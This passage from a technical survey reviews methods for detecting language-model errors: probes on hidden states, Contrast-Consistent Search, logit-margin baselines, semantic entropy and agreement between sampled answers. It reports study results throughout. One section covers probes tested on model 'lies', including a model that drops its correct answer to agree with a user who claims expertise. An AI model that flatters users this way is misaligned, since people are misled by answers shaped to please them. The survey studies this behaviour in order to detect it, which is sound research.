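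They also sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to choose among them. This improved accuracy on all three kinds of question, by 30 to 40 percentage points for some groups of questions on which the model did not favour the right answer. Because all 30 answers were to the same question, a probe that measured only the question's difficulty could not have made these choices. Probes were much worse at recognising questions on which a model keeps repeating one wrong answer.

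### Correct and incorrect programs

Comparing several attempts at the same problem likewise rules out problem difficulty as an explanation. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (Miglani, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) did this for six diffusion language models, which start from a sequence of masked positions and fill them in over several rounds. A sign of an error might therefore appear while the program can still change. The probe was the average hidden state for passing programs minus the average for failing ones. The AUROC at the best layer ranged from 0.68 to 0.82.

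To rule out differences of style, Miglani and colleagues made small edits to programs, such as replacing < with <=, and checked whether the probe still separated passing programs from failing ones. For one model, the AUROC was 0.67 on 392 edited programs from one benchmark and 0.69 on 334 from another. The signal therefore depends partly on what the program does, but these figures are far too low for a dependable check. They may also be somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the best layer using the same scores they report. The models' own output confidence did about as well as the probe.

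Adding random noise to the hidden states lowered the probe's AUROC, but the share of programs that passed stayed fairly steady. Whatever protects a model's output from small disturbances evidently does not protect the signal this probe uses.

Attempts to improve such probes have given inconsistent results. In *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026) tested 576 configurations, varying the prompt, the position of the hidden state, the method of computing the direction, and the programs used to compute it. Each configuration was used to pick the one correct program out of four, so guessing gives 25%. On the BigCodeBench benchmark, the configuration from an earlier study picked correctly 40% to 43% of the time, depending on the model. The best configuration, which averaged the hidden states over the whole program, reached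 71% to 77%.

On a second benchmark, HumanEval, the last token usually worked better than the average, and the best configuration differed from model to model. The choice of training programs mattered even more. When Ribeiro and colleagues computed the direction from artificial tasks instead of BigCodeBench tasks, the configuration that had reached 71% to 77% reached only 16% to 28%.

One possible reason is that each training pair combined the benchmark's own solution with a failed attempt by a language model, so the direction could capture differences in style as well as correctness. Ribeiro and colleagues built new pairs that differed only in a single fault, expecting a cleaner signal. On BigCodeBench, the resulting direction separated other such pairs very well but did not transfer to the original test. Style may have contributed to the earlier success, or a direction learned from small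 artificial faults may fail to detect the mistakes that models make.

### Contrast-Consistent Search

All these probes learn from labels, so they need questions that someone can already answer. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) replaced the labels with the logical rule that a statement and its negation cannot both be true or both be false. Its method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), is the closest thing in this literature to a parity equation.

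Burns and colleagues turned each yes-no question into a pair of statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The hidden states of a pair differ because one statement ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and because one is true and the other false. To remove the difference in wording, they subtracted the average of all "Yes" states from each "Yes" state, and did the same for the "No" states.

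They then fitted a probe p that turns each adjusted state into a probability of being true. Its weights minimise the average over all questions of

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe could achieve this by giving 0.5 to everything, so the second term rewards confidence and is small only when one of the probabilities is near zero. If p(x⁺) = 0.9 and p(x⁻) = 0.2, the terms are 0.01 and 0.04, for a loss of 0.05. If both probabilities are 0.5, the terms are 0 and 0.25, for a loss of 0.25. To answer the question, the method averages p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻). In the first case the average is 0.85, so the answer is yes.

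With probabilities rounded to 0 or 1, the rule permits the pairs 10 and 01 and forbids 00 and 11. This is a parity code with one data bit and one check bit, in which the number of 1s must be odd. Its minimum distance is 2, so changing both bits turns one codeword into the other. A probe that labels every true statement false and every false statement true therefore satisfies the rule as well as an accurate probe does. In their tests, Burns and colleagues chose whichever interpretation of the probe's output gave the higher accuracy. They also described a way to choose between the interpretations without labels. Joining a true statement to a false one with "and" gives a false statement, so the group in which the probe places the conjunction is the false one.

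A receiver's check is fixed in advance, whereas CCS adjusts its probe so that the probabilities of a claim and its negation come as close as possible to adding up to one, whether or not the model has the right answer. If a model has learned that the Battle of Hastings took place in 1067, the probe may give that claim a probability of 0.95 and its negation 0.05. These add up to one, so the false date passes the check. The method can expose a wrong answer only where the probe disagrees with the model's output.

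Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets. With one model excluded because it had trained on most of the data, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own outputs and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. They also tried to mislead the models by putting wrongly answered questions before the real ones. Most models were unaffected, but UnifiedQA's output accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. In that case at least, the hidden states still distinguished the right answers when the model's outputs became less reliable.

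### Other features that satisfy the rule

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that properties other than truth can also satisfy the rule. For any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether a question has an even number of letters, let h be 1 if the property holds and 0 if it doesn't. Setting p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h gives a loss of zero, the lowest possible value, because the probabilities add up to one and one of them is always zero.

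A second theorem applies to any probe and any set of questions. Replacing both of the probe's probabilities for each question with one minus their value reverses its answers but leaves the loss unchanged, provided the loss is slightly corrected to make it symmetrical. In coding terms, both bits can be flipped in any number of pairs, and every pair still passes the check.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems show only that such probes exist. A linear probe may be unable to express most of them, and training may not find them. They therefore ran experiments, mainly with the 70-billion-weight model Chinchilla. They asked whether movie reviews were positive and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The CCS probe's accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, which is chance. In many runs it identified the added word with 100% accuracy.

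To do this while obeying the rule, a linear probe has to give a high probability to, say, "positive" with "Shed" and "negative" with "Banana", and a low probability to the other two combinations. That is the exclusive-or of two unrelated properties. A weighted sum of the two can't compute it, so the hidden states must already have contained some trace of the combination.

In a more realistic test, each prompt introduced Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, then included a sentence such as "Alice thinks it is positive". The probe predicted Alice's opinion instead of the tone of the review. This matters for error detection because ordinary text is full of opinions, and a model has to keep track of who holds them.

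The rule itself may contribute little to CCS's performance. Farquhar and colleagues report an observation by Emmons that a standard method, which finds the direction in which the differences between paired states vary most, is about 97% to 98% as effective as CCS. Their own experiments largely support this. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) notes that both methods rely on truth being the most prominent difference left once the subtraction has removed the difference between "Yes" and "No". This was often the case on the original datasets, but neither method guarantees it.

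### Statements with "not"

Probes trained with labels can also learn the wrong property, as Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) showed in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*. They trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated ones such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In layers 4 to 10 of a 32-layer Llama model, the AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, meaning that the probes ranked nearly every false statement above nearly every true one.

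A probe that detects only whether the city and the country belong together would behave this way. Paris and Australia don't belong together, which makes the plain statement false and the negated one true. Truth again depends on an exclusive-or, this time of a mismatch and the word "not". The statement is false if exactly one of them is present and true otherwise. The early layers seem not to have combined the two yet. By the middle layers, probes trained the same way ranked negated statements correctly.

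Probes trained on easier statements did poorly on harder ones, even at deeper layers. Some statements gave the number of cities on a list that are in a given country. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five, while one trained on the longer lists reached 0.82, so the information was present but in a different direction. The greater sentence length may account for part of the drop.

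The wording of the prompt mattered too. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before simple factual statements, the direction that separated true from false became almost perpendicular to the direction found without it. The question also helped some probes generalize. A probe trained on sums with two operations transferred only weakly to simple facts without the question, but had an average AUROC of 0.96 with it. Having to judge a statement may lead a model to represent different kinds of truth in a common form, which reading alone does not require.

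### One direction or many

An error check would ideally use a single direction, because nobody tells a detector what kind of question is coming next.

Orgad and colleagues concluded that models have many internal signals of correctness. Their probes transferred between datasets that call for similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions, but rarely did better than the output logits when the skills differed. Even the apparent successes are doubtful, because the measure of transfer also counted probes that ranked wrong answers above right ones. Kadavath and colleagues had earlier found that transfer varied by task. When their model was trained only on trivia, its predictions had an AUROC of 0.928 on arithmetic, but 0.687 on programming and 0.606 on guessing the last word of a passage. Training on all four tasks raised these figures to 0.987, 0.881 and 0.853.

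Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that hidden states contain both general and local truth directions. They trained probes on five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. In a Llama model with 70 billion weights, a probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others. This is good evidence for a general direction, since a fact about a fictional character and a step of logic have little in common besides being true.

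The same probes did barely better than guessing, with an AUROC of about 0.55, on two kinds of lying. In one, the model dropped its original answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. In the other, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, and Ying and colleagues counted true statements as lies because they went against the instruction. The second failure is weak evidence against a general truth direction, because a probe for literal truth should fail when the labels are reversed. The first failure is more serious, but it was milder before the model was trained as a chat assistant. Probes for factual truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on such answers before that training and 0.62 after it.

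A probe trained on all the kinds together did well on every one of them, which Ying and colleagues take as proof that a general direction exists. But a joint probe can also succeed by combining local directions. Suppose that true and false statements differ along a direction u in geography and a perpendicular direction v in arithmetic. A probe along u + v then works for both, even though the model has no common representation of truth, but it will fail on a third subject with its own direction. Ying and colleagues suggest that their general directions may be such mixtures. Testing a probe on a subject left out of its training is therefore a better way to check for a general direction.

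There is better evidence that local directions exist. Ying and colleagues removed the general directions from the hidden states and trained new probes on what was left. These probes were still accurate on the subject they were trained on but close to chance on the others.

Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, suspected that poor transfer was partly due to the labels. If right answers in a dataset tend to be short, a probe can learn to detect shortness instead of correctness. They therefore added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trained the probe to predict whether that word was correct. When the four combinations of right or wrong answer and "True" or "False" are equally common, neither the answer nor the added word predicts the label on its own, just as neither of two bits alone determines their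 parity.

They trained on one set of trivia questions, TriviaQA, and tested on two others without further training. The AUROCs of these probes and of ordinary right-or-wrong probes were:

| Model | Test questions | Balanced labels | Right-or-wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 2 billion weights | TriviaQA | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| | HaluEval | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| | PopQA | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Llama, 3 billion | TriviaQA | 0.69 | 0.75 |
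| | HaluEval | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| | PopQA | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Qwen, 3 billion | TriviaQA | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| | HaluEval | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| | PopQA | 0.57 | 0.59 |

Balanced labels gave better transfer in five of the six cases. The cause is less clear, because the two kinds of probe also used different tokens. The added word may prompt the model to evaluate the answer, much as the question did in Poulis and colleagues' experiments.

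Balancing doesn't remove every shortcut. If 70% of right answers are short and 70% of wrong ones are long, a probe that predicts agreement for short answers with "True" and long answers with "False" will be right 70% of the time without any information about correctness. A linear probe can't combine length and the added word in this way unless the model has already done so, but Bhandari and colleagues got their best results from small neural networks, which can.

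All three datasets consist of factual questions, so the results are consistent with either a general signal or one specific to recalling facts. But they are evidence against a single correctness direction, even for factual recall. When Bhandari and colleagues compressed Gemma's 2,304-entry hidden states to 64 dimensions, the probe kept 95% of its advantage over guessing on HaluEval but only 56% on PopQA, which asks about obscure people and things. At 16 dimensions, the probe had no advantage left on PopQA.

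## Comparisons with simpler signals: what hidden states add

A probe's AUROC measures how well it separates right answers from wrong ones using hidden states, but not whether simpler signals would work as well. Errors are also more common when questions are hard, answers are oddly written or output probabilities are low, and an observer can see all of these without reading the model's hidden states. To measure what hidden states add, researchers compare the probe with predictors that use only these simpler signals, with the same labels and the same test.

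### Predicting errors from outside the model

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, used only the questions to predict the errors of a Llama model with 8 billion weights. They passed each question through a separate text encoder with 22.7 million weights, far too few to store many facts, and trained a classifier on the encoder's output. The classifier's AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.83 on six sets of questions.

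The question-only classifier succeeded because errors cluster by subject and type of question. A model may be strong in science and weak in history, and even a guess is right half the time on a yes-or-no question. On a set of factual questions called ParaRel, this classifier scored 0.83, and a probe on Llama's hidden states scored 0.89. When Seo and colleagues used different subject areas for training and testing, the scores fell to 0.58 and 0.70. The probe's lead roughly doubled, so the hidden states did contain information specific to the model, but the question alone accounted for most of the original score.

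In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) used three models of similar size and trained probes on one model's hidden states for a question to predict whether another model would answer it correctly. In mathematics, these probes worked as well as probes trained on the second model's own hidden states. On factual questions, they did so for two of the three models.

One model can stand in for another because any two of them are both right or both wrong on 75% to 80% of questions. Ashuach and colleagues therefore repeated the test on questions that only one of the two models got right. A model's own states then had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions, but still none in mathematics. This test puts the probe on the other model's states at a disadvantage, because any sign that the other model will succeed now leads to the wrong prediction. The 5% advantage shows that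 private information exists, but probably overstates its value on ordinary questions. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) also found little private knowledge in two models with about 70 billion weights. After training on questions and responses, the Qwen model predicted both models' correctness better than the Llama model did.

The text of the answer can also reveal the label. Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) point out in *PARALLAX* that four of six common benchmarks put the correct answer into the prompt. On one of them, HaluEval, measuring the word overlap between an answer and the correct one gave an AUROC of 0.98. A detector in real use would not have the correct answer, but a probe could pick up the same overlap from a prompt that contains it.

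The best trained probes reached 0.91 on HaluBench, where this text comparison did no better than chance. On RAGTruth, which tests whether answers stay faithful to supplied documents, all 22 detection methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57. That test included only about 100 responses, enough to detect a strong signal but possibly not a weak one.

### A model that always answers yes

The logit margin is a harder baseline to beat, because it comes from the same computation as the hidden states. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) compared the two on a task with one-word answers, so that length and style could not reveal whether an answer was right. The model was given some premises and a candidate conclusion and asked whether the conclusion followed. The 600 valid conclusions covered 30 patterns of deduction in 20 subject areas. Another 600 were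 invalid copies with a single change of meaning, such as an added "not".

A Qwen model with 0.6 billion weights answered YES all 1,200 times, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. It was wrong whenever the conclusion was invalid, and only then, so detecting its errors was the same task as recognising invalid conclusions.

The model's logit margin did this with an AUROC of 0.887, without any training. A probe on the hidden states reached 0.964 when tested on patterns of deduction absent from its training data. So most of the information missing from the answers was already in the logits.

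The model answers YES whenever the margin is above zero. Invalid conclusions tended to have smaller margins than valid ones, but all 1,200 margins were positive, and their average was 4.6 standard deviations above zero. Villuri and colleagues therefore raised the threshold from zero to about 2.93. If a valid conclusion has a margin of 3.5 and an invalid one has a margin of 2.4, the original rule accepts both, while the new rule accepts only the valid one. They tested each of the 30 patterns using a threshold fitted on the other 29. Accuracy rose from 50% to 81%.

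Setting the threshold at the median margin worked just as well without labels, but it required knowing that half of the conclusions were valid. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had much the same effect. It moved the average margin almost exactly to zero, largely kept the ranking, and raised accuracy to 82%.

Larger models of the same family left less for a probe to add:

| | 0.6 billion weights | 4 billion | 8 billion |
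|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of written answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUROC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Probe's lead, before rounding | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

The largest model's margins were fine, but its written answers were worse than the mid-sized model's, partly because 113 of them contained neither YES nor NO.

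Even a lead of 0.010 can be useful for catching errors. The middle model gave 82 wrong answers, and the probe was right on 52 of them (63.4%). The probe was right on 95.0% of all 1,200 trials, so it must have differed from about 30 of the model's right answers. Flagging every answer where the two differed would have caught 52 errors, missed 30, and raised about 30 false alarms.

Some of the probe's success did not depend on following the logic. For the smallest model, a probe scored 0.817 when the prompt left out the premises and 0.962 when it included them, so some invalid conclusions evidently sound implausible on their own. Where the invalid version only swapped the roles of two things, the score was 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them, so in those cases the probe did depend on the relation between premises and conclusion.

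### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

Villuri and colleagues distinguish three reasons why a model's answers may carry no information about the right verdict:

- *Miscalibrated.* The margin ranks the cases well, but all the margins lie on the same side of the threshold. Moving the threshold repairs the answers.
- *Concealed.* A probe finds the verdict, but the margin does not rank the cases. The output weights fail to pick up information that the hidden states contain, so only someone with access to those states can recover it.
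- *Absent.* Neither the margin nor a probe does much better than guessing, and there is nothing for such a detector to use.

The small model's failure on the logic task was mostly miscalibration, with some concealment. The researchers then built a maze task to test whether their comparison could also detect when a signal was absent. Each prompt described an ant's moves on a grid, such as "move 3 units left", and proposed a final position. Each false position was the true endpoint of another path with a similar number of moves, so the proposed positions gave no clue by themselves. A probe that received only the position scored 0.500.

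The same small model again answered YES every time. On paths of four to six moves, the margin scored 0.538 and the probe 0.581, so both signals were nearly absent. On paths of two or three moves, they scored 0.587 and 0.704. The probe's lead here was larger than on the logic task, although both signals were much weaker. Concealment can therefore matter more when a model has only partly worked out the answer. A low probe score shows only that a weighted sum of hidden-state entries fails to detect a signal, and a more complex classifier might still find one.

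### When the model writes the answer

Most probing studies let the model write its own answer, which gives simpler signals more information to use. Villuri and colleagues also asked models to write the conclusions themselves, and compared probes with ten features of the visible text, including its length, format and completeness. With labels based on matching keywords, the text features reached an AUROC of 0.870 on new patterns, compared with 0.856 for the probe. With more careful labels from two language-model judges, the gap widened for the model with 4 billion weights. The text features scored 0.947 and the probe 0.818 under a strict standard, compared with 0.970 and 0.837 under a lenient one.

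This happened because these models often failed by writing fragments and half-finished conclusions, which an observer can notice without hidden states. Keyword matching made the problem worse, because a label that depends on the words in an answer is easy to predict from any representation of those words. The result doesn't carry over to answers such as "1066" and "1067", which look equally complete, but it does mean that a probing study of written answers should report how well the text alone predicts errors.

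Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, went further with a baseline that combined most of what an observer could see: the chosen answer, its format, its full text, the prompt, and signals from generation such as token probabilities and agreement between repeated answers. They trained a separate classifier on each of these five blocks and another to combine the scores. Then they added a sixth score from a probe and measured the change.

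They did this for two tasks in computer security. In the first, the model had to recall the catalogue number of an attack technique or software weakness, and an answer counted as wrong if it contained a number that did not exist. The second task was multiple choice. The results for a Llama model with 8 billion weights were:

| Task | Baseline | Hidden states alone | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
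| Recalling catalogue numbers | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
| Multiple choice | 0.769 | 0.792 | 0.808 | 0.039 |

Hidden states did better alone on the first task but added less to the baseline, which already scored 0.971 and left little room for improvement. The baseline had a large advantage there because the same invented numbers could appear in both training and test data, so a classifier could learn to recognise them.

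The two gains are similar in relative terms. Adding hidden states reduced the share of right-wrong pairs ranked in the wrong order by about 14% in the first task and 17% in the second. This share equals one minus the AUROC. For a Qwen model, the AUROC gains were 0.002 and 0.028, although a different way of reading the hidden states raised the first to 0.004.

### Two answers to the same question

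*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) compared pairs of answers to the same question in order to separate correctness from difficulty. The model has 2.6 billion weights and passes each token through the same 48 layers four times. The probe read the hidden states for the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning on synthetic logic questions, before the model had stated an answer.

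The hidden states' advantage over simpler signals shrank when the baseline accounted for question difficulty. In the first comparison, which ignored difficulty, the hidden states predicted whether the eventual answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the token probabilities. On 1,164 new questions, Kirin added six facts about each question to the baseline, such as its length and the number of steps in the proof. The baseline then scored 0.681, the hidden states 0.683, and both together 0.734. The 95% interval for the gain from adding hidden states to the baseline ran from −0.006 to 0.109. One of the six facts was the correct option, which nobody would know in practice, so the baseline was somewhat stronger than a real one could be.

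In 73 pairs of right and wrong answers to the same question, the probe scored the right answer higher 74% of the time, compared with 52% for the baseline. The probe's signal therefore reflected more than how difficult the question was.

The signal was not confined to the hidden states either. A simple classifier based on the words in the same 48 tokens got 75% of these pairs right. In most of the 237 such pairs overall, the model committed to the wrong answer sooner than to the right one. The probe chose correctly in 76% of those pairs but only 52% of the rest, which suggests that both it and the word-based classifier may have been detecting how early the model committed to an answer. Clues in the text could likewise have helped the probe that Orgad and colleagues used to choose among 30 answers to one question.

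On grade-school mathematics, the probe ranked 53% of pairs correctly, which is consistent with guessing. When the baseline included the agreement among several complete answers and their other visible features, adding the early probe did not measurably improve decisions about which answers to trust.

### Recall and truth

Some errors may leave no distinctive trace at all. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that hidden states mainly show whether a model is recalling something it has learned, and not whether the result is true. If a model knows nothing about an obscure person and invents a birthplace, its internal activity differs from normal recall. If it says that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, it uses a strong and genuine association between the man and the city. The same association supports true statements. (The paper's example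 of one is that Obama studied in Chicago, which is false, but he did teach law there.)

To separate the two kinds of error, Cheang and colleagues blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the later tokens and measured how far the model's prediction shifted. They called an error *associated* if the shift was larger than the average for correct answers, and *unassociated* otherwise. For a Llama model with 8 billion weights, 1,406 errors were associated and 7,381 unassociated. They then trained detectors to separate each kind from correct answers:

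| Signal | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state of the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Hidden state of the subject | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the subject on Wikipedia | 0.48 | 0.87 |

The detectors did well when the model was guessing and poorly when it was recalling. Training the model to refuse gave a similar result. When trained on unassociated errors, it refused 82% of new questions that led to such errors, but when trained on associated errors, it refused only 33% of new questions of that kind.

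The sorting procedure accounts for part of this contrast. It puts an error in the associated group when the model depends on the subject's name as much as it does for correct answers, so those errors resemble correct answers by construction. The best detector still scored 0.69, above the chance level of 0.50, so some information about correctness remained even when both the errors and the correct answers involved recall.

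Still, the table shows how a good average can hide poor detection of one kind of error. Only 16% of the errors were associated, so a detector with an AUROC of 0.69 on those and 0.93 on the rest would score about 0.89 overall. The signal in the earlier birthday example also failed to flag dates that the model had learned wrongly. The associated share of errors rose to about 29% for the most popular subjects, and people ask about famous subjects more than obscure ones.

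### Knowledge that the output does not show

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that hidden states contain more than recall and confidence. It pairs each correct answer to a question with each incorrect one, then measures the model's knowledge of the fact by how often a given score ranks the correct answer higher. This is like an AUROC computed separately for each question.

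The study tested three models with 7 to 9 billion weights on about 1,700 questions, such as who wrote a book or which company made a product. For each question, it sampled 1,000 answers and added the correct one if it was missing. The internal score came from a linear probe. The external scores were the probability of the model writing the answer, the same probability adjusted for the answer's length, and the probability of the model replying "True" when asked whether the answer was correct.

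One question was which company produced the Volvo B58, which is a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. The scores from a Gemma model were:

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probability of "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
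| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The probe beat every external score for all three models and all four kinds of question. Its relative advantage over the best external score averaged 40%, equivalent to a rise from 50% to 70% of pairs. It was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama.

For 7.2% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced a correct answer in 1,000 attempts. This goes beyond the finding in *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* that correct answers are often among the model's high-probability candidates, where an observer of the output could find them.

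A misplaced threshold cannot explain these results, because adding the same amount to every margin does not change the ranking. The results also count against a strict version of the recall argument. BMW looks like a typical associated error, since the model connects it strongly with B58, but the probe ranked it below both correct answers.

A stronger objection is that the probe learned from labelled examples, while the external scores had no training. A trained combination of output signals, like the baseline that Li and colleagues used, might have narrowed the gap.

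The practical gain was also small. Choosing the answer with the highest probe score from 1,000 samples was correct 23.7% of the time, compared with 21.2% for the model's ordinary answer. Ranking answers to one question is also easier than flagging an answer on its own. The probe ranked the Volvo answers perfectly but scored both correct ones below 0.5, so a flag with a threshold of 0.5 would have rejected them.

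*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) reports another case where hidden states contained information the output did not. The researchers showed a Gemma model with 27 billion weights its own answers, asked whether each was correct, and let it try again. Among wrong answers that the model changed, a probe on the token just after the original answer predicted which changes would succeed, with an AUROC of 0.614. A combination of the model's stated confidence and its output probabilities scored 0.475, no better than guessing. This baseline was trained too, so the objection to *Inside-Out* doesn't apply, but 0.614 is a weak signal.

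### From AUROC to alarms

The flag from the earlier example, which catches 80% of wrong answers and also goes off for 10% of right ones, sorts 1,000 answers with 100 errors as follows:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 80 | 20 |
| Right answers | 90 | 810 |

More than half of the 170 alarms are false. The flag is still useful to someone with time to check all 170 flagged answers, who would find 80 errors, compared with about 17 in 170 answers chosen at random. The error rate is 2.4% among unflagged answers, compared with 10% overall. But if the system replaced every flagged answer with "I don't know", it would withhold more right answers than wrong ones. With a better model that makes 20 errors, the same flag would raise 16 true alarms and 98 false ones.

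If the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, this flag corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.93, the value Cheang and colleagues measured for unassociated errors. The same assumption gives rough estimates for other AUROCs with false alarms held at 90. For the multiple-choice task of Li and colleagues, the baseline would catch about 40 of 100 errors, and adding hidden states would raise that to about 48. If all 100 errors were associated, with an AUROC of 0.69, the flag would catch about 28.

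## Sampling studies: agreement between repeated answers as a repetition code

Some of the baselines for hidden-state methods included agreement between repeated answers. Agreement can also detect errors on its own, and anyone who can ask a model the same question several times can measure it. It resembles the repetition code, in which the sender transmits each bit several times and the receiver takes the majority. With five copies, the only codewords are 00000 and 11111, so the minimum distance is 5. A receiver who gets 01000 knows that an error has occurred and reads the bit as 0.

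A language model's answers to the same question vary because the software that runs it usually picks each token at random, according to the model's probabilities. In 2023 Wang and colleagues proposed sampling several answers and returning the most common one, a method they called self-consistency. They meant it to raise accuracy, but disagreement between the samples can also be a sign that the answer may be wrong.

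### Five independent answers

Suppose a model gives five answers, and each is wrong with probability 0.2, independently of the others. The chances of a wrong majority are:

- three wrong: 10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² = 0.0512
- four wrong: 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 = 0.0064
- five wrong: 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.0003

If five sampled answers are independent and each has a 20% chance of being wrong, the chance that most of them are wrong is 5.8%. For questions with many possible answers, 5.8% is an upper limit on the error rate of majority voting, because the wrong answers may differ. If two samples give the right date, 1066, and the others give 1065, 1067 and 1068, then 1066 is still the most common answer. According to Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, if independent voters are each right more than half the time, the probability that the majority is right approaches certainty as the number of voters grows.

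A cautious user might accept an answer only when all five samples agree. All five would be right 32.8% of the time and would agree on a wrong answer at most 0.03% of the time. At most one accepted answer in 1,000 would be wrong, but the rule would flag about two-thirds of the questions.

Now suppose the model has learned a false answer to 10% of the questions and always gives it, while on the rest each answer is wrong with probability 1/9. A single answer is still wrong 20% of the time. But the majority answer can now be wrong on about 11% of questions, and taking more samples cannot bring this below 10%. All five answers agree on about 60% of questions, and one in six of these unanimous answers is wrong.

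The samples in the second example are still independent once the question is fixed. Repeated sampling averages out the randomness in choosing tokens, but that randomness did not cause the learned errors. Likewise, a repetition code does not protect against errors already in the bits when the encoder copies them.

### Semantic entropy and self-consistent errors

Comparing free-text answers requires deciding which ones mean the same thing. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar addressed this in 2023 with semantic entropy, and a 2024 paper in *Nature* by Farquhar and colleagues applied it to detecting hallucinations. The method treats two answers as equivalent if each implies the other, groups equivalent answers, and measures how widely the samples spread over the groups. The entropy is the sum of −p log₂ p over the groups, where p is the fraction of samples in each group. If a model answers 1066 seven times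 and 1067 three times, the entropy is 0.88 bits, however it words the answers. For ten samples, the entropy ranges from 0 bits when all the answers match to 3.32 when they all differ.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied the errors that this approach is bound to miss. They compared a model's most likely answer with 15 random samples. If the answer was wrong and all 15 samples meant the same thing, they called it a self-consistent error. They then tested detectors separately on self-consistent errors and on the rest, with equal numbers of errors in the two tests. For the 8-billion-weight model Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ, a set of science questions, the AUROCs were:

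| Detector | Self-consistent errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Token probabilities | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Probability of "True" when asked | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Probe trained on other questions (TriviaQA) | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| Probe trained on SciQ | 0.79 | 0.92 |

Semantic entropy's failure follows almost directly from the definition of a self-consistent error. Such an error has practically no spread across repeated answers, so a right answer can at best tie with it. The probe's drop from 0.92 to 0.79 is more informative, because the definition does not involve hidden states. Self-consistent errors evidently resemble right answers in the hidden states more than other errors do, though the probe can still partly tell them apart.

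Larger models may not solve this problem. In nine models with 1 to 72 billion weights, Tan and colleagues found that self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly with size, while other errors became much rarer. Checking for agreement would therefore miss a larger share of a larger model's errors. The boundary between the two kinds is somewhat arbitrary, since a wrong answer with a 95% chance of appearing in each sample has a 46% chance of appearing in all 15 samples. A model trained to report a confidence that tracks agreement would also miss self-consistent errors.

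### Reasoning makes wrong answers coincide

Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested whether this makes wrong answers more alike. The Qwen3 models suit this test because a user can switch reasoning on or off without changing the weights. Althoubi ran two Qwen3 models in both modes, plus four other models, and sampled eight answers per run to each of 1,171 problems from five test sets, for a total of 74,944 samples.

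The measure is the collision index, the chance that two different wrong samples for the same problem give the same answer. If n samples are wrong and nₐ of them give the wrong answer a, then

C = Σₐ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1)).

Suppose six of the eight samples are wrong, four giving 12 and two giving 15. Then C = (4 × 3 + 2 × 1)/(6 × 5), or about 0.47. It would be 0 if all six differed and 1 if all six matched. Averaged over the problems with at least two wrong samples, the index was:

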